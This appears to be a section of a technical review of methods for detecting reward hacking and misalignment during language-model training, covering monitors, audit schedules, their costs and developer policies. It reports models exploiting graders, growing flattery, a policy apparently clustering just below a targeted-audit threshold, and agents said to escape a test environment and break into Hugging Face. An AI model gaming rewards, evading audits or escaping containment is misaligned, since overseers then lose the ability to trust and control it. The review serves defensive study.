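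Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker substitute for questioning it. About a third of the exploit mechanisms the model could explain when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. The researchers also detected the three abilities in the model's activations slightly earlier, around steps 22, 43 and 96. However, they derived those measurements from the checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had become established, so a developer could not have used them during that run. Asking the questions requires only query access to each checkpoint and a collection of known exploits.

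### Movement inside the model

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an indicator entirely from activations. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the starting model some instructions that embody it and some that contradict it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to a length of one, is the direction d for that trait. At each checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts, take the average activation h, and calculate

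movement along the trait = (h now − h at the start) · d

Each checkpoint yields seven numbers. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs uses them to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The team fitted the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 had a measured misalignment rate above 6%. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the rest. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so they were early warnings.

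The monitor gave almost no advance warning, though, with a median lead of zero steps. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a low-resource screening test to decide when to run a full behavioural evaluation.

The researchers also checked whether the monitor was only detecting that fine-tuning had changed the model. For the same prompts about extreme sports, they trained one set of models on dangerous advice and another on harmless advice. In one model, the harmless advice moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but only the dangerous advice produced misalignment above 6%. The monitor missed 6.2% of the misaligned checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. Evidently, the direction in which the activations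 move gives information about misalignment beyond how far they move.

These error rates depend on how closely a new run resembles the earlier ones. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every misaligned checkpoint until the team refitted it on that model's own runs, and then it missed 16.4%. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned. The method needs access to activations and has not yet been tested on reinforcement learning or on a habit as mild as opening a reply with praise.

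### Sensitivity to the grader

A model might also learn to seek what its grader rewards long before it encounters a grader it can exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues summarise the method and results in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

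They make two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tune each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users would have a negative gap. The conflict between graders and users matters because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might assume users like them too.

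The team applied this to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The grader's influence on honesty grew too. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's promise-keeping depended strongly on whether the documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. The choice of grader made only a small difference to the early checkpoint.

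The team tested the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second exploiting model changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had absorbed the behaviour less deeply. The 33-point gap in an ordinary model suggests that no fixed threshold can serve as an alarm, so a developer would have to compare checkpoints from the same run.

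The lead time is unknown because the o3 results show a trend in the gap but no onset of exploitation to compare it with. They also come from a single run. Each measurement requires fine-tuning two copies of the checkpoint, which is expensive and usually possible only for the developer. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, without considering the grader. A policy that learned to open with praise because of a 3-point tilt could well have such a habit, and its grader gap might not change.

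### Reading the training log

In many projects, the only record is the log of prompts, replies and scores. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches such logs for exploitation, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs whose onsets they had already calculated. The agent can read the step number, prompt, reply, proxy score and rubric, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early replies with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

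The best version found exploitation in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps in dating its onset, or an average of 20 per run. The slow format bias accounts for 82 of those steps, though its estimated onset still fell within the range that different thresholds produce. General-purpose coding agents also found every case but sometimes placed the onset far too early, and one dated self-praise to step 158 instead of 460. Two monitors that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six runs.

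This result is accurate, but it is not a forecast, because the agent works backwards from late replies in which the shortcut is plain. It would have less evidence at an early checkpoint. Still, once the agent has identified self-praise as the shortcut, the developer can write a detector for it and count it from the first checkpoint of the next run. The agent needs less access than any other method here, since it uses neither weights nor activations.

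### New runs and clean controls

An indicator can look good merely because of how researchers chose it. In a run that ended in exploitation, many measurements will have risen beforehand, some by chance and others because they rise in any training run. A fair test uses runs that played no part in choosing the indicator, including some that end well. The methods differ a good deal on both counts:

| Method | Test on new cases | Clean controls |
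|---|---|---|
| Predictive data debugging (Goodfire) | Predictions compared with the results of DPO | Unpoisoned models, for the planted traits |
| Simulation (*SimHack*) | Eight unseen recipes on a larger model | Probably one recipe that stayed below the threshold |
| Importance sampling (EleutherAI) | Kinds of exploit absent from the training set | Two models trained on unrelated data |
| Questions about exploits (Beigi and colleagues) | Same procedure on other models | Changed rewards, starting from a model that already exploited |
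| Trait-space monitoring (Nghiem and colleagues) | 36 runs on three new datasets | 12 of those runs, and 12 more on harmless advice |
| Grader gap (Højmark and colleagues) | Two models that another group had trained | The unmodified versions of those models |
| Log-reading agent (Wang and colleagues) | Six runs with hidden onsets | None among the six |

Trait-space monitoring has the best evidence on false alarms but gives the shortest warning. The questions about exploits gave substantial warning, but their controls began with a model that had already learned to exploit, so they do not show how often the score would rise in a run where the model never learns to. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues trained on the same flawed tests provides a partial check. It rarely exploited them, and its score stayed at 0.10. Wang and colleagues had two runs in which the policy never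 exploited the bias, and including them in the comparison would have shown whether the agent reports a shortcut when there is none.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a developer tests many checkpoints. At 0.9% per checkpoint, with 13 checkpoints per run and independent errors, about 11% of clean runs would set off at least one alarm. If 10 runs in 100 lead to exploitation and the monitor catches nine of them, it will also flag about ten of the 90 clean runs, so roughly half of the flagged runs will be clean. An alarm would therefore be a reasonable basis for running a larger test of the checkpoint, but a poor one for abandoning the training run.

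## When to audit, and under how much pressure

An indicator can prompt an extra check, but the developer still has to choose when the routine checks happen and how many replies each one needs. The cheapest schedule is a single early check, which cannot catch exploitation that starts later. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show how misleading such a check can be. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against reward models of the same size. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. They then calculated the share of the proxy gain that was not real:

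capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy reward)

In one run, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. A developer who checked only at step 50 would have concluded that nearly all the improvement was genuine.

### Four ways to space the checks

Checks at equal intervals will catch late exploitation if it grows slowly. In CHERRL's HealthBench lexical run, the log-odds of the model using the shortcut rose by about 0.1 per step. At that rate, the odds grow 22,000-fold in 100 steps. A model checked every 100 steps could therefore use the shortcut in 1% of replies at one check, which the audit could miss, and in more than 99% by the next.

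A developer can instead run a check each time the policy has moved a fixed distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. This accounts for differences in learning rate. In a pilot run by Wang, Du and colleagues, the policy moved more than 4 nats before the first scheduled evaluation, so they reran the pilot with evaluations every 10 steps. But KL divergence counts every change in the model, and a simple habit adds little to it. Going from praise in 0.1% of replies to praise in all of them takes 6.9 nats, while the policies in the main runs moved between 112 and 261 nats in 600 steps. With a check every 10 nats, praise could go from rare to universal between two checks.

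The remaining option is to run a check whenever a leading indicator moves. OpenAI does something similar during reinforcement learning, though for more dramatic problems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's activations at every sampled token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

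OpenAI's new monitoring system seems to respond quickly. In July 2026, the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, a break-in is visible in a single transcript, while detecting a growing tendency to give praise requires measuring how often it occurs across thousands of replies.

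*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six automatic detectors for reward hacking in games, simulated robots and similar environments. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. They added less than 5% to the computation. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a developer whose raters share a bias doesn't have.

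| Schedule | What it catches well | Onset that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| One early check | Strong biases that spread quickly | Any onset after the check |
| Equal intervals | Slow, steady growth | Growth that fits between two checks |
| Equal KL distance | Runs that change quickly overall | A simple habit that takes few nats |
| Indicator-triggered | Changes the indicator was designed for | An exploit that leaves the indicator unchanged |

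Combining equal intervals with an indicator covers most of these cases, provided the intervals are short enough.

### How long the gap can be

Suppose a behaviour is just too rare to detect at one check. The next check must come before the behaviour passes the highest prevalence the developer will tolerate. If its log-odds rise at a steady rate, then

longest gap = (log-odds of tolerated prevalence − log-odds of detectable prevalence) / growth rate

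If a behaviour appears in 1.5% of replies (log-odds of −4.2), a sample of 200 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance. If the developer tolerates a prevalence of up to 10% (log-odds of −2.2), the log-odds can rise by 2.0 before reaching that limit. In the running example the odds grow fivefold per epoch, so the log-odds rise by ln 5, or about 1.6, per epoch. The longest gap between audits is therefore 2.0 / 1.6, or about 1.2 epochs.

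For the HealthBench lexical shortcut, the same sample and tolerance allow a gap of 2.0 / 0.1, or 20 steps, between audits. CHERRL's slow format bias would allow about 500 steps, although the bias was probably above 10% from the start.

Larger samples lengthen the gap between checks only slowly, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the detectable prevalence. Using 2,000 replies per check instead of 200 raises the gap for the lexical shortcut from 20 steps to 43. Over 600 steps, that means 14 checks and 28,000 replies, compared with 30 checks and 6,000 replies for the smaller sample. When exploitation grows quickly, frequent small checks need far fewer replies than infrequent large ones.

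The developer doesn't know the growth rate in advance but can estimate it from earlier runs on similar data. The fastest rate from those runs is the safest to use. The change between the last two checks also gives an estimate, but it will be too low if growth speeds up. If the log-odds rise by 0.4 per 100 steps early in the run and by 1.6 per 100 steps later, the longest allowable gap between checks falls from about 500 steps to about 125. An interval based on the early rate would then be four times too long.

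The tolerated prevalence should be lower than would be acceptable in a product. Exploitation that training has removed can return quickly, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' coding run, so it may be better to go back to a checkpoint from before the policy learned the exploit. The gap between audits must also allow for the time needed to analyse a sample if training continues meanwhile.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates replies at every step, so a developer can sometimes check frequently for a habit by counting it in those replies, without generating new ones. Wang, Du and colleagues scored 10% of their training replies with the gold reward, using the scores only for monitoring. Their runs generated 512 replies per step, or about 10,000 replies every 20 steps. These replies cover only the training prompts, so they can't show how the policy behaves on others.

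Testing when a behavior began also requires saved checkpoints from earlier in training. After reinforcement learning against one of the reward models in the same study, a Qwen policy left 67% of simple factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% before. It usually explained how to look up the answer instead. The researchers had kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so they could not test when this behavior started.

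### False alarms from repeated checks

If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer compares every checkpoint with the same sample from the starting model, so the checks are not quite independent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower but still far too high.

The running example has a worse problem. The untrained model already opens 0.1% of its replies with praise, so a rule that fails any checkpoint with one flattering reply in 200 would often fail a model that hasn't changed. Requiring more instances fixes this but shortens the longest gap:

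| Flattering replies needed to fail | False alarm over 20 checks | Detectable prevalence | Longest gap (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 2.4% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2% | 3.1% | 0.77 |

The simplest general remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 checks and a total error rate of 5%, each check gets 0.25%. An 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.5% from 0.1% then requires about 5,600 replies per checkpoint, up from about 3,000 without the correction. The developer can also divide the total unevenly, which statisticians call alpha spending. For example, allowing 1% for the first ten checks and 4% for the last ten makes the test more sensitive late in the run.

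A running score lets the developer check the data after every reply. To test whether the rate of flattering replies has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, the developer starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 5 (0.5/0.1) for each flattering reply and by about 0.996 (99.5/99.9) for each plain one. If the true rate is 0.1% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the true rate is 0.5%, the score reaches 20 after about 740 replies on average.

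This method needs a good estimate of the starting rate. It also reacts slowly when flattery starts late, because thousands of plain replies have by then pushed the score close to zero, and flattering replies must first bring it back up. The developer can instead restart the score at each checkpoint and raise the threshold to offset the added chances of a false alarm. With 20 checkpoints the threshold is 400, and at a flattery rate of 0.5% the score takes about 1,500 replies to reach it.

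### Separating bias from drift

Training shifts many small habits at once, so a statistically reliable change may have nothing to do with the bias the developer is looking for. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) encountered this problem in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, which tested whether further training makes language models more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs. They showed models fact-checked claims, each presented as a post by someone with an invented profile, and recorded the probability the model gave to "false". They then compared the starting and final checkpoints of six model families.

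The profiles also included a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet. None of these can affect whether a claim is true, yet training changed the models' reactions to a colour emoji by up to 0.029 on the researchers' scale, or just over 1 percentage point for an evenly balanced claim. This was as large as the job effects the researchers were looking for.

They used the irrelevant details to measure how far reactions drift. Each detail had four possible values, which can be split into two pairs in three ways, so the four details gave twelve comparisons. The drift is

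drift² = average squared change − average squared standard error, or zero if that is negative

A job effect counted only if

change − 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²) > 0

Two models passed, Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 32B, both trained with the Tülu-3 recipe. The effect in OLMo-2 was 0.023, or just under one percentage point, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.044. Meta's own training of Tülu-3 70B's base model did not produce the effect.

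To apply this to praise, a developer could count several harmless features of the replies at every checkpoint and check whether praise has changed more than they have. Choosing these features is difficult because the reward model might favour one of them, as it did the "Okay" openings in Baldo and colleagues' counselling run. Drift matters more for finding the cause of a change than for deciding whether to release a model. If praise has reached 10% of replies, users will see it whatever caused it.

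AlDahoul and Zaki also checked that their test still worked on each model. Each model had to answer in the right format, distinguish true claims from false ones, and show more doubt about someone with a record of false posts. Five of the 11 models they tried failed at least one of these checks. One of them put no more than 3% of its probability on the words "true" and "false" after training. Without the checks, the researchers could have mistaken a broken test for a real result. A developer auditing for praise in a model's replies could ask each checkpoint to open with a compliment and confirm that the detector catches it. All the experiments on open models took about 30 GPU-hours, partly because the researchers read probabilities instead of generating full replies.

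### Choosing the test prompts

A small sample is more likely to reveal a behaviour if it includes the prompts where that behaviour is most likely. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested whether earlier checkpoints can be used to identify these prompts. They gave 741 training checkpoints from 30 open models short moral stories, each with a verdict already written as the model's own. A simulated user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

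Two models can give in to users about equally often but on different stories. In one story, the narrator gives cookies made with peanuts to a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with a model's verdict on this story, the chance that Hermes-3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. The chance for Meta's chat model, trained from the same base, rose only from 49% to 60%.

The researchers listed the 20% of stories on which user pressure had the largest effect on Tülu-3 70B. A list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint, the stage just before the final one, was 90% correct. A list made from another model with the same base was 50% correct, compared with 20% for random choice. Checkpoints before fine-tuning usually predicted little about which stories would affect the final model.

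A developer should therefore choose prompts using the latest checkpoint of the model under test and update the list as training continues. The 90% figure may be optimistic for a longer run, because the final stage usually changed the pattern very little after DPO. Sycophancy was also common enough to measure on every story, whereas praise at a rate of 0.1% is too rare for that. The developer could instead rank prompts by the probability the model gives to a flattering opening. Some prompts should still be chosen at random, since the behaviour may spread to new ones.

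### Testing beyond the planned run

All these schedules stop when the planned run stops. If the developer might extend the run later, or wants to know how close the data is to causing trouble, the audit needs to apply more optimisation pressure than the planned run does.

One way is to train a smaller copy of the model for longer. A copy with one thirty-second of the parameters, trained for twice as many epochs, uses about 6% of the main run's compute. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller ones.

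A small model may not learn the same exploits as a larger one. The smaller coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained did not. Models of any size can easily produce praise, so a small copy should be more informative about praise. But the copy may start with a different rate of praise, and it probably memorises fewer preference pairs, so the timing could still be wrong.

Another way is to weaken the KL penalty. In the running example, lowering the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the share of replies containing praise from 0.3% to 29%. A weaker penalty can also reveal a reversal like the one with rare, well-judged compliments. This test lacks the full protection of the real penalty, so the 29% is not a forecast for the main run.

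Wang, Du and colleagues provide a little evidence about weaker penalties. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold score ended the run 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for weights of 0.01 and 0.05. The difference may be due to chance, because each of these weights had only one run and some runs at the usual weight of 0.005 also showed larger falls.

Comparing reward models by best-of-N selection takes little compute because it needs no training. When the same team selected from 64 replies, the average capture index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

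But best-of-N cannot go very far. Its KL divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 4.5 nats for 256 replies, the most that the team drew for each prompt. Matching the 112 nats of the least-changed policies in the study would require about 10⁴⁹ replies per prompt. Selection also cannot teach the model anything. Under reinforcement learning, one pair of policy and reward model learned to exploit formatting, which accounted for 35% of the proxy reward's excess over the gold score by step 600. At step 100 formatting had made no positive contribution, and best-of-N showed none either. A clean result from best-of-N therefore says little about habits that the policy acquires over hundreds of steps.

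### When audits become part of the reward

Wang, Du and colleagues also varied how often audits took place, but their audits worked differently from checkpoint tests. During training, they chose some replies at random, replaced the proxy reward with the gold score, and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the reply:

reward = gold score − F × (proxy score − gold score − tolerance)

The fine applied only when the part in brackets was positive. The team set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting policy's replies exceeded it. They kept the product of the audit rate and F at 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. They trained Qwen policies for 600 steps, usually with three seeds per condition, and used two AI judges to measure how often the final replies were better than the starting policy's.

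| Replies audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All (gold score only) | – | 75.7% |

The researchers conclude that frequent, mild audits work better than rare, severe ones, and estimate a gain of 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency. Nearly all of this gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, so the benefit may level off. They think rare audits did badly partly because a few very large fines dominated the updates. More frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, which could improve the policy by itself. Auditing 5% of replies without a fine gave a win rate of 68.0%, so the extra gold score explains some of the improvement but probably not most.

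Targeted audits checked a reply whenever its proxy score exceeded a second reward model's score by more than a fixed amount. The win rate was 73.1%, but the share of replies audited grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per audit, targeted and random checks worked about equally well. The policy may also have begun to avoid targeted audits. There were 3.7% more replies than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, although the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero.

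These results come from one small policy and one reward model, and they don't show how often a developer should test saved checkpoints. But they suggest a reason to keep checkpoint tests out of the reward, since a policy can learn to satisfy any rule that affects its training.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, points out that developers change the data or the reward whenever they see a problem during training. Each change may be sensible, but over many rounds the developer selects for models that pass the tests. Keeping some tests in reserve until the end would help show whether this has happened.

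### What developers and regulators require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that developers already typically plan evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. This resembles the schedule based on KL distance, but preference training uses so little compute compared with pretraining that a whole run could fit inside one interval.

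These policies also focus on dangerous capabilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the areas it tracks. A model that reaches "High" in one of them needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Gradually increasing flattery would not trigger either requirement.

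In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines that come closer to auditing a training run. They draw on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to build such arguments before training as well, which it describes as an aspiration.

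According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They recommend reviewing training data, adjusting graders to penalise exploits, and setting thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the same proposal and also lists analysis of earlier runs, alignment evaluations, approval by senior staff, and the ability to pause and roll back. Developers could use earlier runs to estimate the growth rate for the interval rule, and rollback lets them return to an earlier checkpoint after a failed check.

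By November OpenAI had made some of this a requirement. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The reviews alone would not catch late exploitation before the end of a run, because all the preference training could take place between two of them.

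European rules leave the timing of audits largely to developers. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers of the most capable models should run light evaluations at trigger points they choose, based on measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. A six-month interval is far too long to catch a change within a training run, though a review could catch the effect of extending the training later.

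Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should examine intermediate checkpoints too. At the lowest level of access, the evaluator writes a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them. Deeper reviews would cover the training data and the developer's repairs. Apollo's main concern is deliberate deception, which it thinks may be easier to see during training than in the finished model. Its proposal is also practical for gradual exploitation, because the assessment can run during training and need not delay a release.

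### A worked schedule and its cost

Suppose a developer plans to train a 32-billion-parameter model with DPO for five epochs on 200,000 preference pairs, with replies of about 500 tokens. The developer wants to stop training if praise or any of four other named habits appears in at least 5% of replies. Each habit starts at about 0.1%, and judging from earlier runs, the odds of each could grow fivefold per epoch.

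With a detectable prevalence of 0.5%, the interval rule gives a maximum gap between checks of about 1.5 epochs. The developer chooses half an epoch, which is short enough even if the odds grow about 110-fold per epoch. This margin is useful because memorisation can speed up growth. In the earlier simple model of memorisation, the odds of praise rose 34-fold between the first and second epochs. The developer adds two checks, at a tenth and a quarter of an epoch, to look for strong biases, bringing the planned total to 12.

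Between checks, the developer tracks the average probability that the model assigns to a list of flattering openings on 1,000 prompts. If that average doubles, the developer runs an extra check, with at most three extra checks in the training run. Testing five habits at up to 15 checks gives up to 75 tests, so the Bonferroni correction allows each test an error rate of about 0.07%.

Each check uses 10,000 replies to random prompts and 2,000 replies to the prompts where the previous checkpoint was most likely to flatter. The targeted replies are only a further indicator. If the starting model showed a habit ten times in 10,000 replies, a checkpoint fails when it shows the habit about 33 times. A checkpoint that shows the habit in 0.5% of replies has roughly a 96% chance of failing. The developer also counts several harmless features to measure drift and confirms at each check that the detector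 still works.

In the running example, praise would be at 0.2% after half an epoch, and the checkpoint would probably pass the audit. After one epoch, praise would be at 0.5% and the checkpoint would almost certainly fail. The developer would then pause training, draw a second sample to confirm the result, return to the previous checkpoint and look for the cause in the data. The developer would lose half an epoch of training and the time spent investigating.

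To apply extra pressure, the developer also trains two copies with 1 billion parameters for ten epochs each, one with the planned KL penalty and one with a fifth of that penalty. Both finish before the main run starts, and the developer samples 10,000 replies from each after epochs 5 and 10.

The compute estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token a model generates or reads. The judge is the same size as the main model.

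| Item | Cost relative to the main run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 replies from the starting model | 0.3% |
| 12 planned checks | 4.5% |
| Three triggered checks, if needed | 1.1% |
| Training the two small copies | 12% |
| Checking the small copies | 0.8% |

The total is about 19%, most of it for the small copies. Generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does, so the checks could take several times their listed share of GPU time. Without the small copies, the total falls to about 6%, but the schedule provides no evidence about what would happen after the fifth epoch.
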